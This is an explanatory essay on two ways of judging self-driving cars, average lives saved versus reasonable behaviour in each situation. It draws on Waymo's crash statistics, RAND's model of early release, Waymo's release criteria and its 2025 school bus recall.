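# Self-driving cars: lives saved on average versus reasonable behaviour in every situation

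## What counts as lives saved and what counts as reasonable driving

A self-driving car is one that software drives on public roads without a human steering or keeping watch. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs such cars in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. One broad way to judge these cars is to count the deaths and injuries they prevent over all the miles they drive. The other is to ask whether a car behaves reasonably in each situation it meets, including very rare ones. A car that does well by one measure usually does well by the other, but not always.

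An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a car without a human driving or supervising. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineers' standard vocabulary, requires the system to perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. This excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, and features that steer while a human watches the road. The driving task is operating the car in traffic in real time. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, explains that it does not include strategic choices such as the destination.

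Every system also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers designed it to drive. The system has to detect by itself when a road has become too dangerous to go on, as a human driver does. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) gives the example of sudden torrential rain on a day with a sunny forecast.

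Some of the car's software recognises the objects around it and predicts their movement. Another part, the planner, then chooses the car's path and speed. In a common design, the planner generates many paths several times a second, gives each one penalty points for collision risk, delay, discomfort and broken traffic rules, and picks the one with the lowest total.

### Two aims, stated formally

Suppose that engineers divide all driving into situations, and write *s* for any one of them: an empty road at noon, say, or a child stepping out between parked vans. Let *f(s)* be how often the car meets that situation per million miles, and *h(s)* the average harm that it causes each time. The expected harm per million miles is then

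*H = Σ f(s) × h(s)*, summed over all situations.

The expected-harm aim is to make *H* as small as possible. A situation counts in proportion to its frequency, so engineers who pursue this aim work first on common situations and on those that kill. They also accept a change that makes the car worse in one place if it brings a larger improvement in another. Decision theorists use the term "risk neutral" for a person who looks only at expected loss. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning, notes that people facing very large losses are seldom risk neutral in practice.

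For the other aim, let *b(s)* be what the car does in situation *s*, and *A(s)* the set of things that would be acceptable there. The every-situation aim is that

*b(s)* belongs to *A(s)*, for every *s*.

Designers must meet the condition in a situation that arises once in a million miles just as they must in one that arises on every trip. The condition also concerns conduct, whereas *H* concerns results, so someone can drive carefully and still hit a person, or drive recklessly without hurting anyone.

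A parked car causes almost no harm, so *H* means little without a comparison to the harm human drivers would do over the same miles. Nobody can list every *s*: Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* that developers cannot foresee every scenario on open roads, and that a car cautious enough to cover for this would lose much of its usefulness as transport. In practice, then, the every-situation aim means reasonable behaviour in situations the designers know of or should have foreseen, and some sensible response to the rest.

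The benefits that *H* measures are statistical lives saved, meaning deaths that a population can expect to avoid, though nobody can say whose. If a fleet prevents twenty deaths this year, the twenty people saved will never learn that they were in danger. An identified victim is someone whose name and family are known, and who may have a lawyer. Before a crash, nobody can identify the person whom a software fault will kill or the people whom the same software will save. After the crash, only the person killed can be identified.

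### An invented example

This example uses a hypothetical car that has 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Both rates come from the record Waymo publishes for its own cars and a human benchmark, but everything else in the example is made up.

Suppose the car always mishandles one situation, which it meets once per million miles. Other people usually prevent a crash by braking or stepping back, but one failure in 100 seriously injures someone. The fault therefore adds 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, which doubles the car's rate from 0.01 to 0.02.

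| | Serious-injury crashes per million miles | Over 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 0.21 | 21 | |
| Car without the fault | 0.01 | 1 | about 95% lower |
| Car with the fault | 0.02 | 2 | about 90% lower |

The faulty car is still an enormous improvement by the expected-harm measure, but it fails the every-situation measure 100 times out of 100. Nobody could tell this from the rate alone, since a rate of 0.02 is equally consistent with a car that has no systematic fault and is unlucky a little more often.

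Crash counts would be slow to reveal the fault. If serious crashes happen independently, a car without the fault will still have two or more in 100 million miles about 26% of the time, and a car with the fault will have one or none about 41% of the time. A test engineer who staged the situation would see the failure on the first run, but the hard part is thinking of the situation to test.

A person who drives 12,000 miles a year takes more than eighty years to cover a million miles. Many people would therefore never meet a situation that arises about once in a million miles, and those who did would react in different ways. A fleet that covers a million miles a day would meet it about once a day, and every car in the fleet would make the same mistake.

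### Constraints and two tests of safety

Engineers can write a limit on the car's behaviour as a hard or a soft constraint. If the constraint is hard, the planner discards any path that breaks it, however good the path is otherwise. Koopman and Widen propose a hard constraint that would make the car leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is near, whatever collision risk the software estimates. The planner only penalises a path that breaks a soft constraint, so a large enough benefit can outweigh the violation.

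Soft and hard constraints produce different behaviour when a delivery van blocks a lane. Under a soft constraint, crossing the solid centre line might carry a penalty of 50 points and each second of waiting a penalty of one. The car then waits if the expected delay is under 50 seconds, and otherwise goes round the van if the other lane is clear. Under a hard constraint, it waits until the van leaves, which could be an hour. Hard constraints are a natural tool for achieving reasonable behaviour in every situation, but they do not guarantee it. Most people would think it unreasonable to sit behind a parked van for an hour, and a rule that is right in nearly every situation can force the wrong behaviour in a situation its designers did not foresee.

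The industry uses two tests for the car as a whole. One, positive risk balance, sets a limit on expected harm by requiring that automated cars cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) states it as a requirement that switching the system on reduces risk on average, with risk measured by the frequency of injuries and deaths.

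The safety threshold a self-driving car must meet depends on what driving it is compared with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, report that Pennsylvania's death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. The threshold also depends on which crashes are counted. The 2025 framework excludes collisions that other road users cause by misconduct and that the system cannot prevent, whereas Waymo's published rates include crashes regardless of fault.

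The other test, absence of unreasonable risk, is the industry's usual definition of safety. It comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for vehicle electronics, which defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Under the standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". According to Koopman and Widen, manufacturers in practice address hazards one at a time, reducing each until it no longer poses an unreasonable risk, and the standard does not require them to add up the remaining risks.

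That procedure seems close to the every-situation aim, but the definition doesn't set a threshold for acceptable risk. *Risk Management Core* (2023) allows a developer to apply several acceptance criteria at once, which can include a positive risk balance. The UN and EU rules that Nolte and colleagues review define a risk as unreasonable when the overall level exceeds that of a competently and carefully driven car. This is also a comparison of total risk, but with a better driver than average.

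The invented car easily passes the test of positive risk balance. Whether it is free of unreasonable risk depends on who is judging. In May 2026 the engineers' association SAE, in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), proposed wording for UN guidance under which a performance problem is an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is. Under that wording, a fault that injures someone once in 100 million miles might well not count as an unreasonable risk. An engineer who thinks a car should never get the same situation wrong every time would reject the fault without any such analysis.

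### Reasonable care

Courts have judged conduct one situation at a time for much longer than engineers have. Under the law of negligence, a person who injures another by failing to take reasonable care must pay compensation, and reasonable care is what someone of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances. The injured person has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it and a causal link to the injury, as the Arizona Supreme Court set out in *Quiroz v. ALCOA*. To decide whether there was a breach, US courts often use the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a lawyers' summary of the law quoted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*. Its main factors are the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm and the burden of precautions. Under a similar test in a 1947 judgment, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if its burden is smaller than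 the probability of harm times the size of the harm. Reasonable care therefore allows some risk, and *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) finds the European doctrine not vastly different. The weighing can go wrong when a precaution endangers third parties. Perry (2023), in *Harmful Precautions*, imagines a driver who can avoid $500 of expected liability by slowing down at a cost of $50. The driver will slow down even if doing so costs other people more than it saves. The weighing also concerns only one act, so good done elsewhere does not count towards it. Koopman and Widen write that a driver with a perfect record of 40 years is not excused for running a red light drunk and causing a crash.

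For the invented fault, the answer depends on which act a court examines. If it examines the moment of the failure, the chance of a serious injury is one in 100, which is very high for ordinary driving. If it examines the company's choice to leave a known fault in place, the chance per mile is tiny, but so is the burden of repair per mile, because one software repair serves every car. In either case, the 19 serious crashes that the fleet avoids per 100 million miles are no defence if the company could have repaired the fault and kept those benefits. They are relevant only if the repair would have kept the cars off the road.

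### Three levels of decision

The two aims can conflict at three levels, and a different party decides at each.

Koopman and Widen consider a car that rolls slowly through stop signs when it detects no one at the intersection. If a study found that this reduced rear-end collisions enough to improve safety overall, a planner built to minimise expected harm would roll through. They expect that people would still consider this an unreasonable risk, because the car would be breaking traffic law by design and would sooner or later do so in front of a pedestrian its sensors had missed.

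The company has to decide whether to release a version of the software. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), which draws on Waymo's practice, describes this decision as an assessment of the risk that remains in a new deployment. Suppose the company in the example finds its fault just before launch, the repair will take a month, and the fleet would have driven 10 million miles in that time. If people drive those miles instead, they will have about 2.1 serious-injury crashes. The faulty cars would have 0.2, half of them because of the fault. On those figures, delay would lead to 1.9 more serious-injury crashes, so it is hard to call it the cautious option. But if an earlier version without the fault is already on the road, the new version should be compared with that one, and releasing it only adds harm. A company may also be able to avoid the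 choice by keeping the cars away from the places where the situation arises. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* mentions temporary deactivation on certain stretches of road for this purpose.

Regulators decide whether to permit the cars and on what terms. Europe uses type approval, in which a government certifies a vehicle before its maker may sell it. UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems and to demonstrate that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, without federal approval before release. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later require a recall for a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen say the agency tends to identify such a defect as a specific behaviour or design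 flaw behind a pattern of losses. Historically it has not considered whether the vehicle reduces risk on balance, so being 90% safer than human drivers does not exempt a car from recall. But if the hypothetical fault causes one serious injury per 100 million miles, a pattern of injuries would take a long time to appear. The agency would be more likely to learn of the fault through reports of the other 99 failures, which cause no serious injury.

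## Waymo's crash record and the argument against waiting

Anyone who wants to judge self-driving cars by outcomes has one large record to work with. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash in which its car made contact with something, whoever was at fault. The company's newest update, from September 24, 2026, gives these results:

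| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

(For the first three rows Waymo publishes only percentages and differences, from which the counts follow.)

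Waymo's fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimates that this results in 13 fewer injury crashes a week than if people drove those miles, and one fewer serious crash every eight days. At that rate, if the company stopped all its cars for a month to repair a rare fault and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 56 more injury crashes.

Counting crashes also picks up failures that no engineer thought to test for, and it gives each failure a weight that doesn't depend on how much attention it attracts. In a July 2026 statement that Smart Cities Dive reported, Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles and not by one viral video.

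The argument from outcomes supports only fleets with good crash records. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early crash rates in San Francisco, after Waymo had driven about a million driverless miles there and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, had driven about three quarters of a million. Waymo crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, and Cruise crashed much more often. Today the argument can support only Waymo's fleet, because nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage, and Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

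### How the human benchmark works

Waymo gets its data on human drivers' crashes from police reports and on their mileage from state traffic data for the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. For its own crashes, it uses the reports that federal regulators require from every operator of automated cars.

A fair comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles per mile for both. When two human-driven cars collide, that is one crash but two crashed vehicles, while a collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's count. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the first number would make human drivers look about 1.7 times as safe as they are.

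A second problem is that people often don't report crashes to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, whereas companies like Waymo must report every one they know of. To correct for this, Waymo divides the human rate for crashes with any reported injury by 0.68, the estimated share that police hear about, which raises that benchmark by 47%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries and airbag deployments, which probably makes its advantage there look slightly too small.

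Without the correction, human drivers would be estimated to have had about 696 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, which is still very large. But Waymo wrote in its September announcement that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, assuming one injured person for each injury crash avoided. Without the correction, the same method gives 513. The true figure could be higher than 841, since some crashes injure several people, but "at least" is too strong for an estimate that depends this much on one assumption.

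Waymo also reweights the benchmark by location. Suppose that human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and one in the suburbs, and that they do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is then two. If a robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is five, because human drivers would average that on the fleet's routes. Waymo's actual benchmark for serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the mileage data are annual averages.

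Each rate comes with a 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance could have moved it. For Waymo's three serious crashes, the standard calculation gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8. Even at the top of that range, Waymo would be about 85% below the 58 crashes expected of human drivers. The evidence for single cities varies a great deal. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta and reports a 100% reduction in both. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles over the same mileage, so having none is impressive. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet no better than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

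The intervals account only for random variation, not for errors in the choice of comparison drivers or in the underreporting estimate, which comes from national data and may not fit these cities.

### Checks on Waymo's figures

In 2025, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published their method and the results from the first 56.7 million miles in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, sorting crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. This pattern has held as mileage has grown. By June 2026, Waymo had 15 injury crashes of this type, against an expected 404. Its weakest result is in front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes.

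*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers, without using mileage. This method can't give a crash rate, but if intersection crashes have fallen by more than other types, they should make up a smaller share of the crashes that remain. They do, which is consistent with the mileage-based results.

Much of the research on Waymo comes from the company or its partners, and critics have asked for more independent work, as Quartz notes. The most thorough outside study so far comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined about 50 million driverless miles up to December 2024. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by raising the human count, but this study instead excluded Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported.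 The researchers read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. Of 736 incidents involving automated cars from all companies, 159 met this standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymos.

By this count, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Seven other Waymo crashes had an unknown outcome, but counting them all as injury crashes would still leave a reduction of about 72%. The two methods correct the same mismatch from opposite ends, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the correction itself produces the lower rate.

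The study isn't fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and the crash reports, and two of its authors have written methodological guidance with Waymo researchers. The judgments about what a reasonable person would report are also subjective. To check them, the authors looked for signs that police had been involved. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had coded as reportable and 16% of those they had ruled out, so the coding correlates with police involvement.

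San Francisco shows how much the choice of comparison drivers matters. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, while the IIHS figures imply 76% fewer. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 for IIHS. Removing the underreporting correction lowers Waymo's benchmark only to about 4.6. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to geography, because IIHS used drivers from the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo's choice seems better for estimating how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets. But it makes the exact percentage depend on a model of local risk, so the finding that Waymo's injury crash rate is much lower is more reliable than the 90% figure.

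Empty cars also complicate the comparison. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can get hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were empty. Teoh and colleagues call this a statistical bias, but say that putting fewer people at risk can reasonably count as a benefit. The bias can't explain most of the result, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

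Insurance claims data don't depend on police reports. In a study of 25 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, the rate of bodily injury claims against Waymo was 92% lower than for human drivers in general. It was still 90% lower compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety features, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come only from comparing its new cars with a benchmark that includes old ones.

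### What the record leaves open

The record covers city streets in five places without much snow. It doesn't cover freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data happened. Waymo has driven on freeways, but too little for a statistical comparison. The good results on city streets give some reason for optimism about freeways, but speeds are higher there and a stopped car is in more danger.

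The benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymos replace today's traffic. It is less useful for judging how well an attentive person could have driven, and Teoh and colleagues caution that a crash rate below the human average doesn't by itself make a car "safe".

Robotaxis may also add traffic, for instance when they drive empty between passengers or when people take one instead of a bus. On Waymo's figures, replacing a million human-driven miles avoids 3.10 injury crashes, while a million additional Waymo miles cause 0.67. Injury crashes would therefore increase overall only if robotaxis added more than about 4.6 miles of driving for each human-driven mile they replaced.

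Software changes are harder to account for. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because separating them would leave too few crashes in each group. A good overall record is therefore evidence about the company's methods over several years, and only indirectly about its latest version. The record also doesn't rule out the cars behaving badly in particular situations. Despite the low injury rate, Waymo has had to recall its software over its cars' behaviour around school buses and closed freeway lanes.

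Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before it goes out, through a separate review meant to establish an absence of unreasonable risk. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether that review worked, not as proof that the release was safe enough.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Deaths matter most in this argument and are the hardest outcome to measure. Suppose a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile, and that these happen independently. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

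*e*^(−*rn*).

To show with 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is below *r*, its record must be one that a fleet with rate *r* would achieve at most 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives *rn* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The required mileage without a single fatal crash is therefore

*n* ≈ 3 / *r*.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, used the American death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as human drivers. That rate covers all roads and counts people killed rather than fatal crashes. In IIHS data for urban roads other than freeways, human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough.

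Small improvements take far longer to prove. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to have 54 deaths at the 2016 rate, and a fleet that is 20% safer would have about 43. That difference of 11 is only just larger than chance could produce. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out that estimates of this kind use a bell-curve approximation, which becomes inaccurate when deaths are few. Even with a more accurate method, a smaller improvement would take longer to prove.

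Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not establish that self-driving cars were safe before their release, because the fleets of the time would have needed tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles. Waymo's cars now drive 275 million miles in about 16 months, but only because Waymo released them to the public first.

Waymo has not quite shown that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of any highly automated car in the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles Waymo drove in that period, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had none a third of the time. At least two fatal crashes involved a Waymo in 2025. In San Francisco in January, a speeding car ran into vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo.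 In Tempe, Arizona, in September, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another car then struck the rider.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes, because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. It counts three crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, apart from any cases where it is still waiting for a police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with that rate would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. The record suggests a lower death rate but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

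Indirect evidence supports the same conclusion. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran the simulation itself, but the first result is easy to believe because many fatal crashes begin with a drunk or speeding driver.

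The same formula gives the mileage needed to show that a single software release crashes less often than human drivers. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a release would need about 14 million miles without one. If the whole fleet runs the release, that takes three and a half weeks. For fatal crashes, the fleet would have to drive for about eight months without one, and by then the company will probably have changed the software again.

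### RAND's model of early and late release

If cars that drive more safely than humans save lives, then more people will die if we wait for even safer ones. The best-known attempt to estimate how many is *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND. It compares a policy of allowing consumer sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average driver with policies of waiting until they are much safer.

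In simplified form, the number of lives the cars save in a year is

deaths expected without the cars × share of miles the cars drive × how much safer they are.

With 37,000 deaths a year, roughly the US figure for 2016, cars that drive 10% of all miles and are 10% safer save 370 lives. Cars that drive 80% of all miles and are 90% safer save about 26,600. Kalra and Groves added up such yearly figures for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of them:

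| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
| About 90% better | by 2035 | at launch |
| 80% of all US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saves 520,000 more lives in this pair. It saves more lives in the long run in all 500 futures, and in the short run in most of them.

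Very few of those lives are saved in the years when the cars are only slightly safer, because they also drive few miles then. Most of the gain comes later, because by the time the late cars go on sale, the early ones have been just as good for about five years and have had two decades to spread. The result therefore assumes that cars improve faster when the public uses them and that adoption takes decades whenever it begins. The second assumption fits how slowly people replace their cars, but the first is more doubtful because a company can also learn from simulation and a small fleet. If it could reach 90% by 2035 without mass sales, a launch in that year would keep much of the benefit and avoid most of the early crashes. The model can't show whether mass sales are necessary for that improvement. RAND describes it as a tool for working out the consequences of a user's assumptions, not for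 predicting how fast cars will improve or spread.

Nine years later, the early scenario looks wrong in almost every detail. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. Waymo opened its public robotaxi service in Phoenix that year and covered about 74,000 driverless miles. Its cars now drive 4 million miles a week, only about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the United States. If they have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, they have prevented perhaps three or four such crashes so far, so the argument against waiting still depends almost entirely on lives that would be saved in the future.

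The assumption about safety at launch, by contrast, was too pessimistic. In the first peer-reviewed comparison, at 7.1 million miles, Waymo's injury crash rate was already 80% below the human benchmark. The company started with a small fleet in a few places and expanded as the evidence came in. Neither of RAND's two scenarios describes this policy, and Waymo never had to choose between releasing a mediocre car early and an excellent one late.

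There isn't much sign yet that the cars are rapidly becoming safer with every mile, as the early scenario in RAND's model assumes. In March 2026, at 170 million miles, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported 82% fewer injury crashes, and the figure was the same at 271 million. Maintaining that reduction was an achievement, since the fleet moved into new and more complicated areas in the meantime, and a running total is slow to show recent improvement.

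Waymo still cites the RAND study when it explains why it doesn't wait for perfect cars, but it adds that it releases software only after its own safety review. In practice, then, it doesn't follow the rule of releasing anything slightly better than a human. Kalra's spouse was president of the self-driving company Nuro and had worked on Google's car project. RAND disclosed this connection and said it had no influence on the report.

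### The risk of a backlash

The main objection to releasing self-driving cars early is that it might save fewer lives in the long run. A shocking failure could turn the public or regulators against all self-driving cars, and the years of lost adoption might lead to more deaths than the early start had prevented. Kalra raised this objection herself in 2017. She thought the right policy probably lay somewhere between releasing cars that are just better than average and waiting for near perfection.

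Some evidence supports the worry. Teoh and colleagues attribute the end of two development programmes to a single crash each. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. In both cases, one crash affected the programme's future more than its average crash rate did.

RAND estimates that early release would save about 1.1 million lives by 2070 and late release about 580,000. Suppose early release carries some chance of a backlash so severe that the cars save nobody before 2070, and late release carries none. Early release still saves more lives on average as long as that chance is below 47%. If a backlash would only push adoption back to the late scenario, early release does no worse than late release, apart from any deaths the early cars cause. Assuming that late release carries no risk of a backlash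 favours the objection, since a car that arrives in 2040 can have a shocking crash as well.

The aftermath of the Cruise crash also supports early release. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, but Waymo's driverless mileage rose from 9 million in 2023 to 40 million in 2024. The public and regulators seem to have distinguished between the two companies.

But they were judging a small fleet with a very good record. A car only 10% safer than human drivers would be a much harder test. If such cars did all the driving in the United States, about 33,000 people a year would still die on the roads, and every fatal crash would involve a self-driving car. No one could identify the 3,700 people whose lives were saved. Voters could easily ban those cars, even though the ban would cause more deaths than it prevented. The case against waiting is therefore much stronger for cars with Waymo's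 record than for the slightly safer cars in RAND's early scenario.

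## School buses and closed freeway lanes: recalls despite few injuries

Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo recalled its software at least five times: once over stopped school buses, once over flooded roads, twice over closed freeway lanes and once over police hand signals. The company reports no injuries from the school bus failures or from the freeway incidents behind the November recall, and its crash record stayed excellent. The recalls concerned specific driving errors. Waymo reviews such behaviours as well as crash rates before each release, but it had approved the faulty software.

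### How Waymo approves a release

Favaro and colleagues list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Single hazards |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and with what result | Single hazards |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement | Specific behaviours |
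| Collision avoidance testing | Results in staged conflicts that another road user starts | Averages over groups of scenarios |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity | Fleet average |
| Impeded progress | How often and how long cars stop improperly, get stranded or hold up traffic | Fleet average |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and expected rates of violations | Specific behaviours, partly as rates |
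| Vulnerable road users | Conduct close to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | Specific behaviours |
| High severity assessment | Performance in foreseeable scenarios that could badly injure someone | Rare severe events |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst harm that each software bug could plausibly cause | Rare severe events |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Single hazards |
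| Field safety | Problems that appear once the cars are on the road | Single events |

Predicted collision risk is the measure closest to the aim of reducing expected harm. Waymo combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how they might have turned out, and compares the resulting collision rate with that of human drivers. In collision avoidance testing, it compares its software with a model of a driver who is sober and watching the road. It grades these scenarios in groups, so a good result in one scenario can make up for a bad result in another.

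Waymo measures how well its cars obey traffic law partly as a rate. Its engineers turn the law into testable requirements with minimum scores. They compare the expected number of violations per mile, or the success rate per encounter, with a target, and reviewers study a sample of the violations. The paper doesn't give the targets, but suppose the one for stopped school buses were a 99.9% success rate. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). At 3,000 encounters a week, software that just met that target would illegally pass three buses a week on average.

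For rare severe events, engineers list the scenarios that could cause serious injuries and track how often they discover new ones. If they keep finding new scenarios regularly, the list is far from complete. Frequency matters here as well, because they work on the more common scenarios first.

The criteria can conflict. A release might have fewer predicted crashes than the last one but drive past more stopped school buses. Waymo has no formula for such cases, and no criterion automatically overrides the others. The person responsible for each method reports on the release, a steering committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. According to Favaro and colleagues, a single failing indicator seldom determines the decision, though single events have led Waymo to block a release and to restrict cars already in service.

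The Safety Board can also approve a release with conditions. It can leave dense fog out of the operational design domain, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage or assign fewer miles to a city where conditions are less certain. A cap limits the harm from faults that nobody has found yet, since halving the miles halves the expected harm.

Favaro and colleagues rightly say that a sound decision needs evidence about both average outcomes and acceptable behaviour, and so they call the choice between the two a false one. But that evidence doesn't determine what to do with a release that improves the average and misbehaves in one situation. At Waymo, senior managers make that judgment. Without seeing the targets, an outsider can't tell whether the managers missed a particular fault or accepted it.

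### Atlanta, Austin and the first recall

American drivers must generally stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus with red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside such a bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the other side.

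The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on October 17. The opening document, NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident and no crashes or injuries. The agency thought there had very likely been others, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The fault came from a conflict between two sensible instructions for Waymo's cars: stay stopped for a school bus, and avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that a software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, so the car drove on. Tests of either instruction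 alone might not have revealed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date but may be a separate event, because the filing doesn't name a place and NHTSA says the Atlanta car stopped first. Engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in the number of passes. On October 30 a safety committee ordered a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. With the fix, the instruction to avoid an obstruction no longer takes priority over the instruction to stay stopped.

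Waymo told the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) on November 5 that it had updated the software. The district's lawyers replied on November 20 with a letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo's assurance. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

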